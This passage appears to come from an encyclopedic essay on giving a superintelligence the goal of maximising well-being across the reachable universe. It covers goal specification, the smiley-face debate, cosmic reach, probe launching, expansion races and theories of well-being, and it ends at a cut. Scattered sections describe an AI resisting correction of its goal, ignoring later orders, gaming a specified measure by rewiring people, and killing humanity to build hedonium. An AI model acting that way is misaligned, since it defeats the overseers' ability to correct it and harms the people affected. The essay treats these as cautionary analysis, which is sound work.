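# Using superintelligence to maximise well-being in the reachable universe: specifying the goal and deciding whose welfare counts

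## The proposal and its parts

Maximising well-being with a superintelligence is an idea from moral philosophy and AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. The proposal is to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks, and give it the single goal of producing as much well-being as possible in the accessible region, the part of the universe that something leaving Earth now could ever reach. Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life or an experience goes for the being who has it. The idea extends utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, to an agent that might be able to rearrange galaxies. It is also a standard cautionary example, because an AI that took the goal literally might conclude that the matter in human bodies would produce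 more well-being if it were used for something else.

An early version came from Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) rejected fixed laws for robots because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent lawyer would find the loopholes. Instead, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour led to it. These machines would care only about humans and have no values in their own interest, so this was not yet a plan for the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was arguing against the proposal on a mailing list by December 2002 (Yudkowsky, 2002, *Re: FAI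 and SSSM*). *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes a more lasting objection from a later book chapter, in which Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces once it had the power to do so.

The cosmic-scale version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considers an AI told to find out what is objectively right and do it. Suppose it finds that an act is right only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. In a passage quoted in the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the AI would then convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Everyone would probably die, because simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way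 to produce pleasure. Bostrom preferred a compromise that sets the Milky Way aside for humans and animals and gives the AI the other hundred billion galaxies.

### Why the goal has to be put in

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Someone may have to specify well-being as a machine's final goal, because even a highly intelligent machine might not work out for itself that well-being matters and adopt the goal. Bostrom (2012) gave the main reason for this doubt in *The Superintelligent Will* with the orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and an agent can use that skill to pursue almost any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few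 exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some moral facts motivate every fully rational being who grasps them, an AI could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

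Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence, which by definition outdoes humans at everything of interest, including ethics, ought to see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and change its goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent deciding whether to change its goal needs a standard for comparing goals, and its standard is the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser would evaluate a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would yield more paperclips, which it almost never would. One exception is a threat from a stronger AI that promises a huge number of paperclips in return for the switch. Häggström's reply seems right for a strict maximiser, but future AI systems may not be strict maximisers, and Häggström also leaves some room for the possibility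 that objective moral truths would change the conclusion.

According to the thesis, a superintelligence's only goal could be to maximise well-being, but it could also be to maximise something that merely resembles well-being. Bostrom adds that this does not make either kind of superintelligence easy to build. A superintelligence also has a reason to resist later corrections to its goal, because it will achieve more of its present goal if it keeps that goal. An error in the specification could therefore last for a very long time.

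### The formula and its five choices

The goal can be written in one line:

Choose the policy π with the highest value of E[ A(w₁, w₂, w₃, …) | π ]

A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that might come up. Each *w* is the lifetime welfare of one being that is in the accessible region and has standing, meaning that its welfare counts in the goal. *A* is the aggregation rule, which turns the list of welfare levels into a single value for the outcome. The simplest rule adds the levels up.

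*E* stands for expected value. An AI cannot be certain what a policy will lead to, so it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. A policy with an even chance of producing 100 units of value or nothing has an expected value of 50, so it ranks above one that guarantees 40.

When the stakes are cosmic, this rule gives great weight to small changes in probability. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that cutting the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. Suppose civilisation could use the stars at a steady rate for a billion years. A ten-million-year delay would lose one per cent of the total value, and raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point would gain the same amount. Galaxies last for several billion years,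 so the acceptable delay is even longer.

Anyone who wants to use the formula has to settle which region counts, what *w* measures, who has standing, what *A* is, and how to get the goal into a machine. Each choice matters. In an invented case with no uncertainty, an AI must choose between two policies. Under Keep, ten humans on Earth have lives worth 50 units each, and nobody else exists. Under Build, the AI diverts resources from the humans to run 1,000 digital minds (minds on computer hardware) near a distant star, leaving the humans with 20 units each. Each digital mind repeats one simple pleasure worth 1 unit in total. Suppose the digital minds are conscious and the AI starts out adding up every being's pleasure, wherever that being is.

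| Choice changed | New setting | Keep | Build | The AI picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone's pleasure, everywhere, summed | 500 | 1,200 | Build |
| Region | Only the Solar System counts | 500 | 200 | Keep |
| Measure | Achievement and friendship count, pleasure does not | 500 | 200 | Keep |
| Standing | Only humans count | 500 | 200 | Keep |
| Aggregation | Average welfare instead of the sum | 50 | about 1.2 | Keep |
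| Getting the goal in | The AI has learned to count human smiles | 500 | 200 | Keep |

The humans score the same on achievement and friendship as on pleasure, and they smile in proportion to those scores. Any one of the five changes reverses the decision on its own, even if every fact about the two outcomes stays the same.

The literature has less artificial examples of how a measure of well-being can fail. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an all-powerful genie that enforces a moral theory to the letter, and ask what such a machine would do with various definitions of pleasure. If programmers define pleasure as the "pleasure gloss" that certain regions of the human brain add to sensations, the AI could rebuild human brains so that people feel as much of it as possible while lying motionless on the ground. If they define it as anything that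 works as a reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the AI might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each running its signal up to the highest number it can. Defining the goal as happiness raises a similar problem. In 2006 a correspondent objected that a happiness-maximising AI could just find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that not all happiness is drug-induced ecstasy, and appealed to the psychologists' distinction between hedonic well-being (feeling good) and eudaimonic well-being (living well). If he is right, the formula needs a measure of living well.

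The sign of *w* alone could determine what the AI does. Häggström considers the possibility that every sentient being, whatever it reports, has more suffering than pleasure over its life, perhaps because evolution has deluded us about our own happiness. The highest achievable total would then be zero, and the AI would reach it by exterminating all sentient beings.

Hibbard warned in the original column that aggregating welfare could be dangerous, because a machine that maximised average human happiness might find its behaviour reinforced when unhappy people died. Bostrom compares two kinds of utilitarian who differ over whose welfare counts. One counts the loss of every worthwhile life that might have existed, and so should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict. The other cares mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway, and so has some reason to hurry, since people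 alive today may die of old age before the technology that could save them arrives. That utilitarian has to weigh this risk against the chance of a catastrophe.

Getting the goal into the machine differs from the other four choices because the developers can write down the right formula and still end up with an AI that pursues a different one. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this problem. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) protested that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any human does and would certainly not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. Hibbard also called it contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a picture from a face.

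The objection is that an AI could see every difference between a person and a molecular smiley face and still classify the smiley face as a smile. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines a training set in which humans have labelled some smiles as positive examples, and some frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. One rule that fits all the labels excludes molecular smiley faces from the category "smile", and another that fits equally well includes them. Since no molecular smiley faces appeared in training, the rule the AI learns depends on how it generalises, and it may not be the rule the humans wanted.

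Yudkowsky thought that even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not have solved the problem, because a powerful enough AI could wire human faces into permanent smiles. By 2004 Hibbard had revised the design so that people's agreement would keep training the machine's model of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would then mass-produce things that agree.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, but still rejected the objection about smiley faces and now called it moot. The conceded error is quite close to the permanent smile, and Yudkowsky seems to have been right on the main point, that an agent's ability to tell two things apart does not settle which of them it values. A different response is to have the AI work out the goal for itself. Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition,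 for example, the AI would do what humanity would want if humanity knew more and had reflected longer.

### The case for the proposal

Why would anyone want to build such a thing? The argument needs four premises:

1. Welfare matters wherever and whenever it occurs.
2. More of it is better.
3. A superintelligence could produce vastly more of it than anyone else.
4. An agent should do what produces the most.

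Together, the premises imply that a superintelligence ought to maximise welfare across the accessible region, but they do not quite imply that people should build one with the formula as its final goal. The fourth premise also applies to the builders, and it implies that they should install whichever goal can be expected to lead to the most welfare. That might be a more modest goal if they are likely to specify the formula incorrectly.

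The first premise rules out giving a life less weight because it is far away or a billion years in the future. Non-utilitarians can accept this too. Bostrom argues that leaving the stars unused is an enormous loss on many views of what makes a life good, including those that value flourishing, relationships or noble character, as long as they do not discount the future or give one person's welfare less weight because many others are also happy. These two conditions can be relaxed slightly. Opponents of the premise usually appeal to partiality, arguing that people may, or even must, give extra weight to those who already exist or who stand in some special relation to them.

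In the proposal, "more is better" means that creating additional happy beings improves the world. The main objections to this come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different beings exist. The principle seems harmless when the same people exist either way, although other critics hold that something besides the amount of welfare matters too, such as how equally it is spread.

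The third premise is mostly factual. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes over ten trillion potential human lives, a cautious figure that counts only biological humans. The numbers are far larger for minds run on computers. *Superintelligence 8*, which summarises a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, estimates that the resources that might ultimately be available could support at least 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) compares focusing on superintelligence to robbing banks because that is where the money is. There are doubts about whether an AI could reach so many resources, whether digital minds would feel anything, and whether anyone could get such a machine to pursue the goal.

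The fourth premise faces the objections that moral philosophers have long raised against utilitarianism. On many views, some acts, such as killing everyone alive, are wrong even when they lead to the best result, and on others nobody has a duty to give up everything for the greater good. Bostrom's wish to keep the Milky Way also conflicts with the premise. He grants that it means not always putting moral permissibility first, but maintains that it is consistent with placing great weight on morality. Häggström shares the wish but doubts the consistency, because what happens in the other galaxies is the same either way, and in the Milky Way the choice might be between 10²⁴ thriving beings and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones.

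## How much of the universe an AI could reach

The AI in the proposal can produce well-being only in places it can reach, and physics appears to limit those. Gravity holds each cluster of galaxies together, but space is expanding, so the distances between clusters keep growing. In 1998 astronomers found that this growth is speeding up. They attribute this to dark energy, a property of empty space that nobody understands. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy never weakens, and distances between clusters will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

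### The edge of the affectable universe

Picture a map of where every galaxy is today, printed on a rubber sheet that stretches as space does. The galaxies stay roughly where they are on the map, but a ray of light crosses less of the map each year, because every part of it has become longer. If distances doubled exactly every 12 billion years from now on, light leaving Earth today would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that, and so on. The total would never pass 17.3 billion. In general the limit is

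R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts R at 16.5 billion light years. This is slightly less than in the example because the doubling time is shorter at present than it will be later.

Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years measured the same way, because the light now arriving from its edge set out when space was far smaller. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe has about (16.5/46.4)³, or 0.045, of the observable universe's volume, and roughly 95 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach. Space continues beyond both limits, perhaps for ever,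 and an infinite universe causes problems for a goal that adds up welfare.

Ord calculates from an estimate of galaxy density that the affectable universe holds about 17.5 billion galaxies, and rounds this up to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. About three galaxies slip out of reach each year, which is only one part in five billion of the total. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach.

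Speed matters much more than an early start. A probe that maintains a constant fraction of light speed can travel that fraction of the distance light could, so at 10 per cent of light speed an AI could reach only a thousandth of the volume. It also might not be able to use everything it reached, because about 98 per cent of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible.

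### Launching the probes

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to show that a civilisation could reach billions of galaxies using the resources of one solar system. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and automate any task that people do.

1. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and whatever else it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a mass of 30 grams, since an acorn of one gram can already build an oak. They also work out the cost for a 500-tonne replicator, based on a much more conservative design from 1980.
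2. The probe has to stop when it arrives, so it also carries rockets. The faster it travels, the more fuel it needs, and this fixes its mass at launch.
3. Dust will destroy some probes on the way, so the civilisation sends two to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99 per cent of light speed.
4. The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines mine Mercury for the material, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each new collector powers more mining. Because the growth is exponential, the whole planet is gone in about 31 years.
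5. Launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnetic coils, fire the probes straight at their targets.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Distance reached (light years) | Galaxies reached | Launch time with the swarm's full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
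| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title come from the fusion case. A 15-tonne probe moving at 80 per cent of light speed has about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, so launching 1.52 billion of them takes about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If the collectors turn a third of that into usable power and the launchers transfer half of that power to the probes, supplying the energy takes six hours. With the 500-tonne replicator it takes 11,400 years, which is still a short time on a cosmic scale.

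Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. By their formula, about 31 probes per galaxy are enough at 99 per cent of light speed, but ten times as much dust would raise the number to 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion. Slower probes would fare much better because they can survive larger grains. The top speed, and with it most of the reachable volume, is therefore much less certain than the energy budget, which looks fairly secure.

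Even their highest count is far below Ord's 20 billion, partly because they assume a lower density of galaxies (170 billion bright ones in the observable universe, where Ord estimates 400 billion). Their probes also coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them, whereas Ord's limit is for light, which never slows down. Adjusting Ord's unrounded figure for the lower density and the shorter distance gives about 3.9 billion galaxies, close to their 4.13 billion.

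Coasting reduces a probe's range more at lower speeds. According to *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a probe launched at half of light speed would get 90 per cent further if it kept re-accelerating than if it coasted, and so could reach almost seven times the volume. Stopping once every billion years to refuel and launch again would give nearly all of this gain. An AI willing to make stops could therefore reach many more galaxies than the table shows.

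### From stars to lives

Bostrom's calculation of what delay costs uses a much smaller region, the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom takes 10⁴² operations per second as the computing power that advanced technology could get out of one star, and 10¹⁷ operations per second as enough to simulate a human brain:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ per brain = 10³⁸ minds at any one time

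If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives. The biological version assumes that about 10¹⁰ humans could live around an average star, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay forgoes about 30 trillion lives, in line with Bostrom's cautious figure of over ten trillion.

The two versions differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, so whether simulated minds have any welfare affects the total far more than whether the AI can reach four billion galaxies or 20 billion. The estimate of 10⁴² operations also depends on designs that nobody has built.

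Bostrom's conclusion that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should put safety first still holds, even though these numbers seem like a reason to hurry. Ord's figures strengthen the case. If the only loss from waiting is the galaxies that move out of reach, raising the chance of success by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years.

Waiting also wastes energy, because stars burn fuel while nobody is using their light. This loss may be small too, if an AI could get energy by dropping matter into black holes. Doing so turns 5.7 per cent of the matter's mass into light, whereas less than 0.1 per cent of the mass of stars will ever leave them as starlight.

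The AI might even choose to wait before using its energy, because the universe is cooling and the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature (Landauer's principle). Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the background temperature will be a trillionth of what it is now, so the same energy could in theory run a trillion times as much computation. This is an upper bound, since hardware may never work reliably in such cold, and some physicists dispute that waiting is useful at all.

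### If dark energy is weakening

All of this assumes that dark energy is constant, which is now seriously disputed. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. In March 2025 its team presented three years of data that suggest dark energy is weakening. If so, the expansion of the universe would still be speeding up, but by less and less.

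Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, report that DESI's measurements combined with the afterglow of the Big Bang favour changing dark energy at 3.1 standard deviations, or 4.2 with supernovae added. If dark energy were constant, discrepancies that large would occur by chance about once in 500 tries and once in 37,000 tries, respectively.

News from 2026 has mostly added to the doubts about the standard model. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported further evidence, from a new catalogue of exploding stars, that dark energy is changing. The final results of another large galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). The expansion still seems to be accelerating (Lea, *Dark energy is still accelerating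 the expansion of the universe*, June 2026), but that is compatible with dark energy that has only begun to fade.

Experts still disagree about DESI's result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by it. The cosmologist George Efstathiou, told that the odds of a fluke are 1 in 50,000, is even more confident than those odds would imply that the team has misinterpreted its data.

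If dark energy weakens, the number of galaxies an AI could reach depends on how far it weakens. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 in the standard model. Ord explains that if w settles anywhere between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies can ever be reached, much as in the standard model. Above −1/3 the limit disappears, and a probe could in principle pass any number of galaxies. Ord doubts that this would provide infinite resources, because most matter would probably have decayed by the time probes arrived and other civilisations would claim their own shares. Below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation would have far less time.

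Expansion could also reverse. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) models dark energy as a field that behaves rather like a ball near the top of a hill. For billions of years the expansion of space acts as friction and holds the ball almost still, so dark energy looks constant. As the expansion rate falls, the ball starts to roll and dark energy weakens. If the bottom of the valley lies below zero energy, the total energy density of the universe will eventually fall to zero, and the universe will then stop expanding and collapse.

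Fitting this model to the data gives a 93.8 per cent probability that the valley bottom is below zero. This figure assumes that the model is right and depends on which parameter values the analysis treated as plausible beforehand, so it is not the overall chance of collapse. The best-fitting version of the model lies in the other 6.2 per cent, where no collapse follows, which suggests that the high probability comes largely from those starting assumptions. The model also doesn't predict when a collapse would happen.

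When Gialamas and co-workers removed 194 nearby supernovae from the analysis of DESI's first-year data, the preference for changing dark energy almost vanished. But the three-year data show a preference even without supernovae, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the idea. A maximiser would have to plan for several possible futures. Waiting could multiply the computation it can do if the universe keeps expanding and cooling, but a long enough wait could lose everything if the universe is going to collapse.

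### Other civilisations and expansion races

Another civilisation may already have claimed part of the reachable region. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) models two civilisations that expand at the same speed and keep whichever galaxies they reach first. Suppose that, as our first probes leave, astronomers on Earth see another civilisation just starting to spread, three billion light years away. It has been expanding while that light travelled to us, so if both civilisations travel at 90 per cent of light speed, it has already covered 90 per cent of the distance to Earth.

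Better technology can therefore leave the latecomer worse off. By Olson's formula, if both sides expand at half of light speed, we would get about 35 per cent of the volume we could have had without a rival. At 90 per cent of light speed we would get about 6 per cent, and at 99 per cent less than 1 per cent. The absolute volume we would get is largest when the top speed for both sides is around three quarters of light speed. Two such rivals, at the same distance and a right angle apart in the sky, would completely enclose us at any speed above about 76 per cent of light speed.

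Nobody has seen a civilisation like this, and it is a simplification to assume that the first one to reach a galaxy always keeps it. How much a welfare maximiser would lose also depends on what the rival does with its galaxies. If the rival fills them with happy beings, total well-being may be only slightly lower.

A civilisation that cared about happy beings might lose out to competitors that expand faster. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that evolution among colonists favours those who use up resources to speed their expansion and leave nothing for later use. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, disagrees. He imagines the Eudaimonians, who want to turn star systems into rich and happy lives, racing a neighbouring civilisation, the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they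 can behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies and only then start producing welfare.

Carrying the extra goal would barely slow a probe. A probe needs a huge amount of technical and astronomical data anyway, and instructions about what to do after the race might add a billionth to that. Data is only a small part of a probe's mass, so the instructions might slow the probe by a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by about a hundredth of a light year, which is negligible next to random differences in the distances between stars. Digital copies with error correction also mutate far less than living things, so the probes would be unlikely to evolve into Locusts on the way.

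Hanson replied that the strategy works but takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a patient human. Another critic pointed out that the Eudaimonians might have to use much of what they win to defend it.

Shulman's argument works only if the reachable region is finite. In a universe without a limit on how far anyone could travel, the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything, even if the Eudaimonians were only one part in a trillion slower. If dark energy fades enough to remove the limit, the region would grow, but the case for the Eudaimonians would weaken.

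Differences in starting resources may matter more than differences in goals. Sandberg finds that when two groups set out from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the group with more resources can beat the other to every target because it can launch faster probes. A civilisation that wanted a good outcome would therefore benefit from settling the rules before anyone launched.

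### Settlements that can never report back

Once the probes have gone, most of them are beyond supervision. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the 16.5 billion light years or so that light can still travel as a budget. A probe that flies to a settlement at distance R, at a fraction v of light speed, uses up R/v of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each message between the settlement and home then uses up another R. The furthest settlement that can exchange n messages with home satisfies

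R/v + nR = 16.5 billion light years

If v is close to 1 and settlers need to send only one message home, R is about 8.2 billion light years, half the maximum. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so seven eighths of the settled region could never send a message home. This fraction is smaller for slower expansion, but it is more than half of the final volume at any speed above 26 per cent of light speed.

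Correcting a mistake takes two messages, a report of the problem and a reply. Near light speed, this exchange is possible only within a third of the maximum distance, a region that contains about 4 per cent of the reachable volume.

The home civilisation could still send messages outward without waiting for reports. By Ord's figures, a correction that left 100 million years after the probes would reach about 98 per cent of the affectable galaxies. However, someone would have to discover the mistake from what happened at home or in the nearer settlements. The probes would also need a goal that included obeying later orders, an option Shulman mentions. A superintelligence that already has a fixed final goal has a reason to ignore any message that would change it, so without such a provision the probes' goal has to be right when they leave.

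The goal also has to stay the same. Ord warns that values could drift so far over billions of years that a civilisation never achieves its original aims. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan reduces this risk because the probes fly directly to their targets, so even the most distant settlement is only one or two rounds of copying from home.

Olson notes that an AI whose goal concerned only its home planet would have no reason to settle places too far away to send anything back. A welfare maximiser would settle them too, since it would value a happy life there just as much as one closer to home. If it were wrong about what makes a life happy, it would repeat the mistake everywhere it settled.

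## What well-being is, and what maximising it would produce

A theory of well-being has to specify what is good for someone in itself. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts this with wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else. What is good for someone also differs from beauty and moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a good quality in the painting but is not good *for* the painting.

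In 1984 Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more detailed map, but Parfit's is still the standard one. For people alive today it seldom matters much which theory is right, because friendship, love and interesting work are pleasant, most people want them, and they appear on most lists of what is good for us. An AI that could design new beings from scratch could separate pleasure, satisfied desires and the goods on those lists from one another.

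Maximising well-being might produce super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) assumes that a digital mind with the right design could be conscious, and describes nine ways in which it could be a super-beneficiary. Five of these depend on which theory of well-being is correct, and the other four work under almost any theory. Robert Nozick called such beings "utility monsters" in 1974, a name Shulman and Bostrom avoid as potentially offensive.

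### Hedonism and hedonium

According to hedonism, a being's well-being is the pleasure in its life minus the pain. Pleasure here covers every pleasant experience, from eating to finishing a proof. Jeremy Bentham measured it mainly by duration and intensity, which amounts to

w = ∫ h(t) dt, over the being's whole life

where h(t) is how pleasant its experience is at time t, with negative values for pain.

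The main attraction of hedonism is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. Hedonists also argue that friendship and knowledge are good for people because they make life more pleasant, whereas there seems to be no further explanation of why pleasure is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* replies that people who think other things are good in themselves can explain friendship's value just as well by what friendship is.

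Nozick's experience machine is the best-known counterexample. You float in a tank while electrodes give you whatever experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. If pleasure were all that mattered, you should plug in for life, but most people feel they should not. Some of this reluctance may have nothing to do with well-being. People worry that the machine will break down or that nobody will look after their families, or they prefer the life they already have. When they imagine they have been in the machine all along, they are much more willing to stay.

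Roger Crisp's version of the case avoids most of these complications. In Pummer's retelling (*Lopsided Lives*, 2017), life A is full of pleasure, friendship, knowledge and love. Life B feels the same from the inside, but a supercomputer generates all of it and the friends do not exist. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good, but life A seems better to many people. A hedonist can answer that people who value friendship for its own sake end up with more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly. That might explain the intuition that life A is better, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong.

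Another counterexample concerns adding up pleasure over time. A soul in heaven can choose between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If a human year contained a million times as much pleasure as an oyster year, the oyster's life would be better if it lasted more than 80 million years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill tried to defend this answer by ranking some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, above any amount of animal pleasure. The usual objection is that if Shakespeare is better for some reason besides being more pleasant, then pleasantness is not all that matters.

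A machine with Bentham's theory as its goal would choose the oyster if oysters produced the most pleasure from a given amount of resources. They almost certainly don't, so it would look for the arrangement of matter that does, which is called hedonium. Some people call it utilitronium, although according to EA Forum's *Hedonium* that word can also cover matter arranged to produce whatever else a utilitarian regards as ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

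Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons to think that engineered minds could be far happier than we are. The first is hedonic skew, the share of time a mind spends feeling good. Pleasure and pain evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, so our enjoyment of food depends on hunger, and boredom and tolerance dull most other pleasures. A designer could leave these limits out. The second is hedonic range, how intense a pleasure can get. A few moments in a fire can permanently end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal matters nearly as much, because starving takes weeks. Our worst pains may therefore have evolved to be much stronger than our best pleasures. An engineered mind could have pleasures at least as strong as those pains.

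In *How Much Should We Give a Joymachine?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines an AI whose joys are a hundred times as intense as ours, come a hundred times as fast and run in a hundred parallel streams, so that it feels a million times as much pleasure per second as a human. One such machine, Hum, has a humanlike psychology, works as an accountant and feels a million times the usual satisfaction when the columns add up. Another, Sum, is as simple as possible and feels only a plain buzz of pleasure. Since Hum and Sum feel the same amount of pleasure, a hedonistic maximiser would build whichever took fewer resources to make, very likely Sum.

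How simple Sum could be depends on what pleasure is. If it is a feeling, as many philosophers think, an AI might be able to produce that feeling with very little else around it. Others think pleasure involves an attitude. On Chris Heathwood's account, for example, a sensory pleasure is a sensation that you want to be having and believe you are having. Hedonium would then have to contain minds with at least a few beliefs and desires.

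### Desire theories and minds that are easy to please

On a desire theory, a being's well-being is the total strength of its satisfied desires minus the total strength of its frustrated ones. A desire is satisfied if what the being wants is actually the case, whether or not the being ever finds out. Suppose a mother wants her child to be alive and happy. It is better for her if the child is alive and happy but she believes it is dead than if the child is dead but she believes it is alive, even though the first belief makes her miserable. Many parents would also prefer the first situation.

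Desire theories explain why people refuse the experience machine. They want real friends, and the machine provides only the impression of having them. On these theories, what is good for a person also depends on what that person wants, which appeals to anyone who dislikes paternalism.

The standard counterexample to the simplest desire theory is a person whose strongest desire is to count blades of grass. The counting is compulsive and brings no pleasure, yet the theory implies that the person's life goes very well if they succeed. Most of us would rather cure this desire than satisfy it. Some desire theorists accept the implication, arguing that other people's desires often seem odd from outside. Others hold that well-being depends only on satisfying reasonable desires, or only on satisfying desires the person also wants to have.

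An AI that maximised satisfied desires could do much better than creating grass-counters, who need grass to count. Shulman and Bostrom suggest minds with *inexpensive preferences*, such as a wish for there to be at least fourteen stars, or for someone to press a particular red button at least once. A single press would satisfy every mind with the second wish, so one button could be enough for all of the 10³⁸ minds in Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster. These minds might not need to be conscious if having a preference depends only on how a system behaves.

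Stricter theories of well-being would take more resources to satisfy but would not change the outcome much. An AI could make minds that want love, knowledge and achievement, as we do, and put them in virtual worlds where these are always easy to get. It could also give them smiles, feelings of joy and a wish to have the desires they have.

The same goal would give the AI a reason to change what existing people want. Suppose it could turn a child who hopes to be a firefighter into an addict with very strong cravings and a permanent supply of the drug. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires at each moment, the addict's life might well score highest.

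One solution is to count only desires that exist whatever the AI does. This excludes the addict's cravings and the desires of a billion new minds that want fourteen stars. But if the AI created a billion minds whose desires were all frustrated, those desires wouldn't count either, which seems a serious flaw.

Shulman and Bostrom are less sure about minds with superhumanly *strong* preferences. Standard decision theory defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so "a million times stronger than a human's" means nothing without a common scale for comparing welfare between beings.

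### Objective lists, flourishing and tireless achievers

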